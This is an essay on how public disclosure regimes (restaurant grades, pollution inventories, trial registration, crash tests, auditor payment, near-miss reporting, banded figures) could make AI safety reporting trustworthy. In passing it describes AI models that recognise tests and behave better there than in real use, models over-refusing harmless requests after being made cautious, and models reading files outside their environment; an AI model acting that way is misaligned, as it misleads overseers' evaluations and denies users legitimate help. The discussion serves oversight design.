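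Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result in a reply. They still found a clear decline compared with central and northern California, but no significant decline compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have affected nearby counties too. This could have happened if, for example, restaurant chains changed their practices across the region, but the outbreak is the simpler explanation because it was also regional.

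The reanalysis doesn't overturn the finding that inspection scores rose, but higher scores don't necessarily mean cleaner kitchens. Ho's *Fudging the nudge* found grade inflation in San Diego and very noisy grades in New York. Grades can't help diners choose if nearly every restaurant has an A, and they may mislead diners if a second inspector would often have given a different grade.

Voluntary disclosure causes other problems. From 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to post their inspection grades. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade, although one might expect all but the worst restaurants to post theirs so that customers wouldn't assume the worst. Among restaurants with an A, the better ones were less likely to post it than the worse ones, perhaps because a restaurant with a strong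 reputation feels no need to prove itself.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories must estimate how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and the end of the 1990s.

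James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the first inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day it came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. This is fairly good evidence that publication had some effect, though studies of emissions and the headline figure both rely on what the companies reported.

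Part of the reported fall came from reporting thresholds rather than from less pollution. For most chemicals, a factory must report its releases only if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds a year. If a factory that releases a tenth of what it processes cuts back from 26,000 pounds to 24,000, its real releases fall by 200 pounds, but its reported releases fall from 2,600 pounds to zero. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that such thresholds could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

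De Marchi and Hamilton compared factories' reports with government air monitor readings in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) and found that large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in the readings. The total pounds of chemicals emitted is also a poor measure of danger, since a factory can replace a large amount of a mild chemical with a small amount of a very toxic one.

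### When disclosure should work

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil set out the best-known general account in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They argue that disclosure works when it becomes part of the everyday decisions of the people who use the information and of the organisations that disclose it. This requires several steps:

1. Users notice and understand the figure at the moment they make a choice.
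2. They care enough about it to choose differently, and have an alternative to choose.
3. The discloser notices that their choices have changed.
4. It responds by improving the thing measured, and not just the figure.

The Los Angeles grades seemed to satisfy all of this, and Fung, Graham and Weil treated them as a success. The Transparency Policy Project has since added Ho's findings from San Diego and New York to its case study, which is drawn from the book. The reanalysis removes much of the evidence behind one of the theory's best examples, though it doesn't refute the theory.

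Heart surgery fits the theory less neatly. According to *Professional autonomy and surveillance*, patients generally don't use published results to make decisions. New York's hospitals still responded to the results, and some of the sickest heart attack patients ended up in teaching hospitals, which may have been better. Doctors and managers seem to have cared about their reputations even without losing patients. Users can therefore include colleagues, referring doctors, investors and journalists, but this makes the theory harder to test, because almost anyone can count as a user.

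Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are far more sceptical. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that mandatory disclosure mostly fails because it requires lawmakers, disclosers and readers all to do their parts well, which they rarely do. People don't read most disclosures, don't understand many of those they read, and face too many to study them all. Simplifying disclosures doesn't solve this, because the choices themselves are still complex. They argue that people want advice instead. Lawmakers like disclosure because it looks cheap and offends few people, even when a direct rule would protect the public better.

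This is a strong argument against giving ordinary users a 210-page system card, but a weaker one against publishing it for specialists, who read such documents for a living and can turn them into advice. Investors reacted to the inventory within a day, though it was of little use to most families near a factory.

### Who would act on an AI safety figure

Whether these mechanisms exist for AI mostly has to be inferred. Just as a diner who picks a dirty restaurant may get sick, a bank whose AI agent reads outside emails would bear much of the loss from an attack, so it has good reason to compare prompt-injection rates. It can also choose a model with a lower rate, since the rates on Gray Swan's tracker differ greatly between models. Fung, Graham and Weil's first two steps are therefore plausible for this kind of figure, at least among large customers with security staff.

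Catastrophic risks are different because the harm falls on people who didn't buy anything, so reports on these risks resemble the inventory more than a restaurant grade. A customer who chooses a model with weak safeguards against biological weapons is in no more danger than someone who has never used it, and might even prefer it because it refuses fewer requests. Any pressure on the developer would have to come from investors, regulators, insurers, journalists or its own staff. Laws that require publication may help these groups, but they would need to tell a good result from a bad one, which is difficult when a summary contains no scores.

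The most promising way for public reporting to work is probably the one seen in New York's hospitals, which improved without pressure from customers. A hospital that learns it has too many deaths can look for the cause, and so can a developer that sees an outside tester break its model. But the developer can also train the model on that particular test, which hospitals couldn't do because they are always treating new patients.

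When a developer doesn't publish its results, the omission is as hard to interpret as a missing restaurant grade, because even a company with good results may think its reputation is enough.

### Easier patients and easier tests

Developers can choose easy tests more easily than surgeons can choose low-risk patients. If a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of plain requests and 30% of jailbreak attempts, its developer can report only the 1% by leaving out the jailbreaks. This doesn't deny anyone an operation, as turning away high-risk patients can, but it hides the weakness from customers. Outsiders can limit selective reporting by choosing the tests themselves.

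Refusing harmless requests is a closer parallel to turning patients away. Suppose a test has 900 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and a model answers 10 of the harmful requests and refuses 18 of the harmless ones. After its developer makes it more cautious, it answers 5 harmful requests and refuses 90 harmless ones. A card that reports only unsafe answers would show the failure rate falling from 10% to 5%, but not the rise in refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 10%. The users refused might include the biologists and security researchers with the most valuable work to do. OpenAI's hub dealt with this by scoring harmless requests separately.

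The lesson from Dranove and colleagues is to count everyone who could have been affected. For an AI model, this means counting all requests, including those a filter blocked or passed to another model, and all versions the developer tested, including those it dropped.

Changes in recording can also look like changes in safety, as with NHTSA's crash counts. The Los Angeles case shows that timing can mislead too. If a developer starts publishing incident rates after an unusually bad month, the next few months will probably look better even if it has fixed nothing.

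### Evidence from AI so far

Direct evidence that a published AI safety result changed a purchase, a release or a policy is hard to find. A system card usually comes out on the same day as the model, so publishing it can't have affected the decision to release that model, although the prospect of having to publish it might have. OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5 as having reached its High threshold is evidence that test results influence safeguards, but OpenAI had those results before the public did.

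The clearest responses have been to expert criticism. For example, Anthropic revised its February risk report after METR raised objections, though METR was reviewing the report by arrangement. Public pressure seems to have led OpenAI to publish the figures in its safety hub, but that doesn't show whether the figures had any effect once published. The state reporting laws suggest that lawmakers want safety results, but don't show that lawmakers have acted on any.

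Purchases would be the easiest to study. Gray Swan published results for many models at once, and some companies sell access to models from dozens of developers through a single service. If one of these services released its usage figures, researchers could check whether customers moved away from the models that did worst on prompt injection. Customers who run agents should react more than those who only chat, because they have more to lose from an attack. Comparing the two groups would also help separate the effect of the tracker from that of price cuts and new releases in the same weeks.

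## Rules other fields use to make reports trustworthy

Several fields have rules that make it harder to produce misleading figures. Medical researchers register their trials in advance, independent testers crash cars in standard tests, and outside auditors check factories' pollution. Pilots report their own mistakes in confidence, and telephone and internet companies report the number of secret government requests they receive only as a range. Each rule has a known weakness that would probably carry over to AI.

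### Registering medical trials

If a drug does nothing and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. The United States opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Researchers who register a trial there before it starts have to name its primary outcome, the main result they will measure, so they can't choose the most flattering one later.

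Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large US government-funded trials of heart drugs and supplements. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 later trials. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance, but none of the earlier ones.

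Registration is a plausible cause of the drop, because 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If researchers had been free to choose the outcome after seeing the results, between 48% and 56% of these trials could have claimed success, about the same as the 57% before 2000. Among trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables that measured deaths or events such as heart attacks, about half found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards, so the older trials did not succeed only because they measured easier things, such as blood pressure.

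Kaplan and Irvin don't claim to have proved that registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care also improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the funding agency became more involved in designing trials. Since every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the data can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000.

Registration has done less to get results published. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of certain clinical trials to post results within a year of the last main measurement. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020) that sponsors had posted results for 63.8% of the 4,209 trials that were due, and on time for only 40.9%. The US government had the worst record as a sponsor, posting results on time for 31.4% of its trials.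 Fines can exceed $10,000 a day, so a sponsor a year late could owe more than $3.6 million, but DeVito and colleagues saw no sign that regulators had fined anyone. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a missing AI report will probably have as little effect if the attorney general never seeks it.

Results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov may not match those published in journals. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy in 74% of late-stage trials in leading journals. Some of these may be trivial, but nobody could have found them without the registry.

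Many major medical journals also enforce registration by refusing to publish trials that were not registered in advance. AI developers publish their own system cards, so no journal editor can reject them.

### A checklist that accounts for everyone

CONSORT, a checklist introduced in 1996 and expanded in 2001, covers what researchers should report once a trial is over. Its best-known part is a diagram showing how many people joined, dropped out and were included in the final analysis. In Kaplan and Irvin's sample of large, publicly funded trials, 17% of those before 2000 and 56% of later ones included the diagram.

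A similar diagram would suit AI tests. Suppose a developer plans 500 tasks, drops 40 because the harness crashed, and reports that the model solved 368 of the remaining 460, or 80%. If the model caused the crashes, those 40 tasks should count as failures, and the score should be 73.6%. The existing AI checklists could add this diagram with almost no extra work for developers, since the harness normally records every run.

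### What registering an AI evaluation would involve

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template for registering studies of how AI agents behave. Before collecting data, researchers would state:

- the exact model version, its settings and the full text of the prompts;
- how many prompts and models they had already tried;
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the result that would support their claim;
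- how they will treat refusals and garbled answers, and which model will grade the rest.

Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for a number someone has just seen to influence their estimate. Depending on the model, prompt and other choices, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher who ran many versions and published only one could have supported any of these conclusions.

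*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to all kinds of AI evaluation. Evaluators would send their goals, methods and project plan to a time-stamped repository before the main data collection, and list any departures from the plan in the final report. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that teams attacking a model also register the lowest failure rate they want to be able to detect. If a team registered a rate of 1 in 10,000 but ran only 300 trials, it would have to explain why it ran too few to detect that rate.

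Some AI evaluations are already partly preregistered. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute reports that its testers write and approve their experiments, and even a draft report, before they get access to a model. The institute calls this preregistration, but the plan is internal rather than public, and it leaves out the final prompts, which staff adjust once they have the model. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome of their laboratory trial of novices. No leading developer seems to publicly register its safety tests before running them, and according to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI conferences and journals don't require researchers to register experiments either.

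Two research projects show how public registration can work. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its full method on 25 March 2026 and then applied it to six models released afterwards, so nobody could have seen the results before registering. Independent trackers could easily copy this by registering their tests for the next round of releases. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) registered five runs of a research agent but changed the plan after seeing the first three, deciding to count a pilot run whose result was already known and to stop one run early. It reported this as a deviation, so readers can decide how much it matters.

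### Objections to registration

John Horton and colleagues have argued that there is little point in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need registration more, since researchers can run hundreds of versions and publish one. Vaccaro is right about the danger, but registration only partly removes it. A developer could run a test privately, see a good result and then register the plan. Developers are supposed to list earlier attempts in the template, but a dishonest one could leave them out. An auditor with access to the company's logs could check for missing attempts.

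Preparing plans in advance can be practical even when time is short. The AI Security Institute does so because it often has little time with a model before release. A developer that releases a model every two months could reuse most of its plan each time.

Some plans would be dangerous to publish, such as a detailed test of whether a model can help make a weapon. Carro and colleagues allow private registration for such cases. A developer could also publish only a cryptographic hash of the plan. The hash is a short string of characters computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters a word. An auditor could later use it to confirm that the plan was the original. But a company could publish hashes of ten different plans and reveal only the one that suits its results, so a registry would need to show how many plans each company has filed.

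The most useful thing to register is the result that would change the decision, such as the number of days of expert work Mythos 5.2 would have had to replace to cross Anthropic's weapons threshold. The institute says its long-term goal is to define such results in advance.

### Crash tests and designing for the test

IIHS, the American insurers' research body, crashes cars in standard tests and publishes the ratings. In August 2012 it introduced a test that most carmakers had not designed for, in which a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph (Insurance Journal, 2012). Of the first 11 cars tested, all luxury models, only three got one of the top two ratings. Mercedes-Benz, Audi and Lexus models got the lowest rating.

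IIHS's *Status Report* says carmakers steadily improved their results by redesigning vehicles with the test in mind. But Michigan Public's *Many cars still having trouble with IIHS small overlap crash test* (2014) reports that two years later, six of 12 small cars got one of the top two ratings, and only one got the highest.

Cars with good crash-test ratings seem to be safer. IIHS has found that in real frontal crashes, drivers of cars rated good in its older frontal test were 46% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. But some carmakers improved only what the newer test measured, which was protection on the driver's side. In 2016 IIHS ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did as well there.

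An AI version would need someone other than the developer to write new questions that the developer has never seen. A model that scores 95% on a familiar test and 70% on a new one of equal difficulty has probably learned a lot that applies only to the first test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that independent bodies keep such tests under controlled access. These tests are expensive when experts have to write the questions, and each use risks exposing the questions because prompts normally pass through the developer's servers. Some testers withheld their private questions from Fable 5 for this reason.

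### Cars that recognised the test

According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold certain diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Yacobucci (2015) puts the number of affected cars in the United States at nearly half a million.

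Volkswagen's cars passed the emissions tests, so more tests of the same kind would not have caught the software. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that suspicion began in 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on the road. After the discovery, regulators announced that they would add tests to look for such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

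US law bans software of this kind in cars. A law could also ban developers from deliberately training a model to behave better in tests than in ordinary use, but it would do little about a model that learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Regulators would still need the equivalent of measurements on the road. An outside tester could grade a random sample of real conversations, with personal details removed, and compare the failure rate with the rate in tests. OpenAI made a similar comparison for conversations about mental health, but did both measurements itself. Users' privacy is a serious objection, though the developer could run the tester's grading software on its own servers and release only the totals.

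### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in a two-year study of 473 factories, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half the factories kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for being accurate.

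Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true share was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a measurement met the standard. The new system also led factories to cut pollution.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal, because an auditor who knows that someone else may measure the same chimney has a strong reason to report honestly.

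Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them, as industrial plants in Gujarat once chose and paid their pollution auditors, but on a much larger scale. The main agencies used to charge investors instead, and they switched at different times. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. While Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Moody's ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's switched in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

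The US commission on the financial crisis reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. The way rating agencies were paid doesn't explain all of these downgrades, because bad models and falling house prices also contributed. In 2010 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study a system that would assign rating agencies to certain securities. The SEC completed the study but never adopted the system.

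AI auditing is closer to credit rating than to the reformed system in Gujarat. Illinois will let developers choose and pay their auditors, and readers often can't tell how a company chose the people who tested its models. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside testers. Seventeen gave no information on how the evaluators were selected and paid. Some of these were developers' reports on their own tests, where readers could guess this information, but the outside testers' reports included it no more often.

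A Gujarat system for AI would need a list of qualified auditors, a fund that all large developers pay into, random assignment, and a second team to repeat part of the auditors' work. The staff cost would be small for companies of this size. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks, so five such reviews a year would occupy about three people full time. Finding qualified auditors would be harder, and developers would object to showing their secrets to an auditor they had not chosen, who might review a rival next. Accountants handle this with confidentiality rules, but they don't usually see information that would let one client catch up with another.

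A second team could rerun a benchmark, much as one in Gujarat remeasured a chimney's emissions, but it would find it harder to recheck a judgement that catastrophic risk is "low". Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues reviewed audit systems in several fields in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) and concluded that audits are unlikely to hold AI developers to account unless the institutions around those audits are carefully designed.

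### Confidential reports of near misses

A Semafor columnist compared AI today with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of science and regulation to become safe. One later step was a system for learning from mistakes that hadn't killed anyone. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew descended too early. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before, but had warned only their own company.

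Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report safety incidents to NASA. NASA doesn't regulate aviation, so people have less reason to fear it. It removes identifying details before sharing a report. The aviation regulator also agrees not to fine reporters or suspend their licences for an accidental violation if they file within ten days and meet some other conditions. Accidents and crimes are excluded.

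NASA has received more than two million reports. It publishes many of them in a searchable database, with identifying details removed, and sends out safety alerts and a monthly newsletter. The volume of reports is good evidence that people trust the system. The system's effect on safety is harder to establish, because flying became safer for many reasons over the same decades. NASA also warns that the reports can't be used to measure how often something happens. The same is true of reports in AI incident databases.

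Reports also achieve nothing unless someone acts on them. Pilots had reported close calls with helicopters near Washington's Reagan National Airport for years before a helicopter and an airliner collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed that developers share more information about AI incidents, including through joint channels. A reporting system modelled on aviation's would take reports from individual engineers as well as companies. It would need a recipient with no power to punish them and a promise of leniency for honest mistakes. California's system keeps reports confidential but does not promise leniency, and the public gets only aggregated figures. A published description of each case, with the company's name removed, would be far more useful to other developers trying to avoid the same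 fault.

AI incident reports would be difficult to keep anonymous because there are so few leading developers. Thousands of flight crews could have made a given cockpit error, but anyone who read the news would recognize OpenAI in a report about a thousand agents attacking a model-sharing site. An organization that handled AI reports as NASA handles aviation reports might have to delay them or publish them in groups.

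The system would also need to exclude accidents from confidential reporting, as aviation does. A confidential report would suit an incident in which a model reads files outside its test environment without causing harm. But if a model breaks into another company's computers, public investigators should examine the case as they do plane crashes. Without this exclusion, developers could use confidentiality to hide the events the public most needs to know about.

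### Publishing in bands

American companies that receive secret national-security requests for customers' data are not allowed to publish the exact number, but a 2015 law lets them publish a range. They can report twice a year in ranges of 1,000, 500 or 250, or once a year in ranges of 100. The narrower ranges generally come with less detail about the types of request.

A band looks like a confidence interval but means something quite different:

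| | Band | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Does the publisher know the exact figure? | Yes | No |
| Can the true value lie outside? | Only if the publisher is wrong or lying | Yes, in about 5% of such intervals |
| Is the middle more likely than the ends? | Not necessarily | Usually |
| Does more data make it narrower? | No | Yes |

If a company reports 0 to 499 requests in each half of a year, readers know that it received between 0 and 998 in total, but very little about the trend. A move from 0–499 to 500–999 could mean anywhere from 1 to 999 more requests, and a company that stays in the same band could have had an increase of up to 499.

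The main weakness is that the lowest band starts at zero, so a company with no requests looks the same as one with several hundred. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish more precise figures and lost, after the government argued that exact numbers could help adversaries work out which services it was watching. There is little evidence on whether the bands have changed anyone's behaviour, though they tell the public more than a complete ban on publication would.

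AI companies could publish ranges instead of completely redacting some figures in their reports, especially growth rates, staff time and scores on dangerous tests. In its August risk report, for example, Anthropic could have published a range of "1.75 to 2" instead of saying only that AI had "not yet" doubled its pace of progress. That would have shown readers how close the threshold was without revealing to competitors how to go faster.

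A band like this should come with a second band for the upper end of the confidence interval. Otherwise, "1.75 to 2" would look safely below the threshold even if the data were compatible with 2.8. Someone other than the developer should set the band edges before the result is known. One edge should be at the threshold, because a band of "1.5 to 2.5" would hide whether the company had crossed it. For serious incidents, zero should have its own band.

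Bands work only for numbers, and much of what Anthropic removed from METR's November report was analysis, such as the reasons to expect or doubt a coming bottleneck.

### Which problem each rule addresses

| Rule | Problem it addresses | What it can't fix | First step for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Choosing the outcome or the best run after seeing results | An easy test, or results nobody posts | Register the result that would change a decision |
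| CONSORT diagram | Runs that disappear from the score | False records | Account for every planned run |
| Standard tests | Developers who choose their own tests | Products designed for the test, or that recognise it | Fresh questions and checks against real use |
| Random assignment and central payment | Auditors who want to be hired again | Claims that nobody knows how to check | A shared fund and repeat tests |
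| Confidential reporting | People who hide their own mistakes | Reports that nobody acts on | A recipient that can't punish |
| Bands | Complete redaction of sensitive numbers | Secret arguments, and poor measurement | Fixed edges, including one at the threshold |

Developers could easily adopt registration, the diagram and bands on their own. They have much less reason to give up choosing their auditors, so that change would probably require a law. The rules also work better together. A registered plan is much harder to fake if an independent auditor can read the logs, and readers can trust a band only as much as they trust the person who has seen the exact number.
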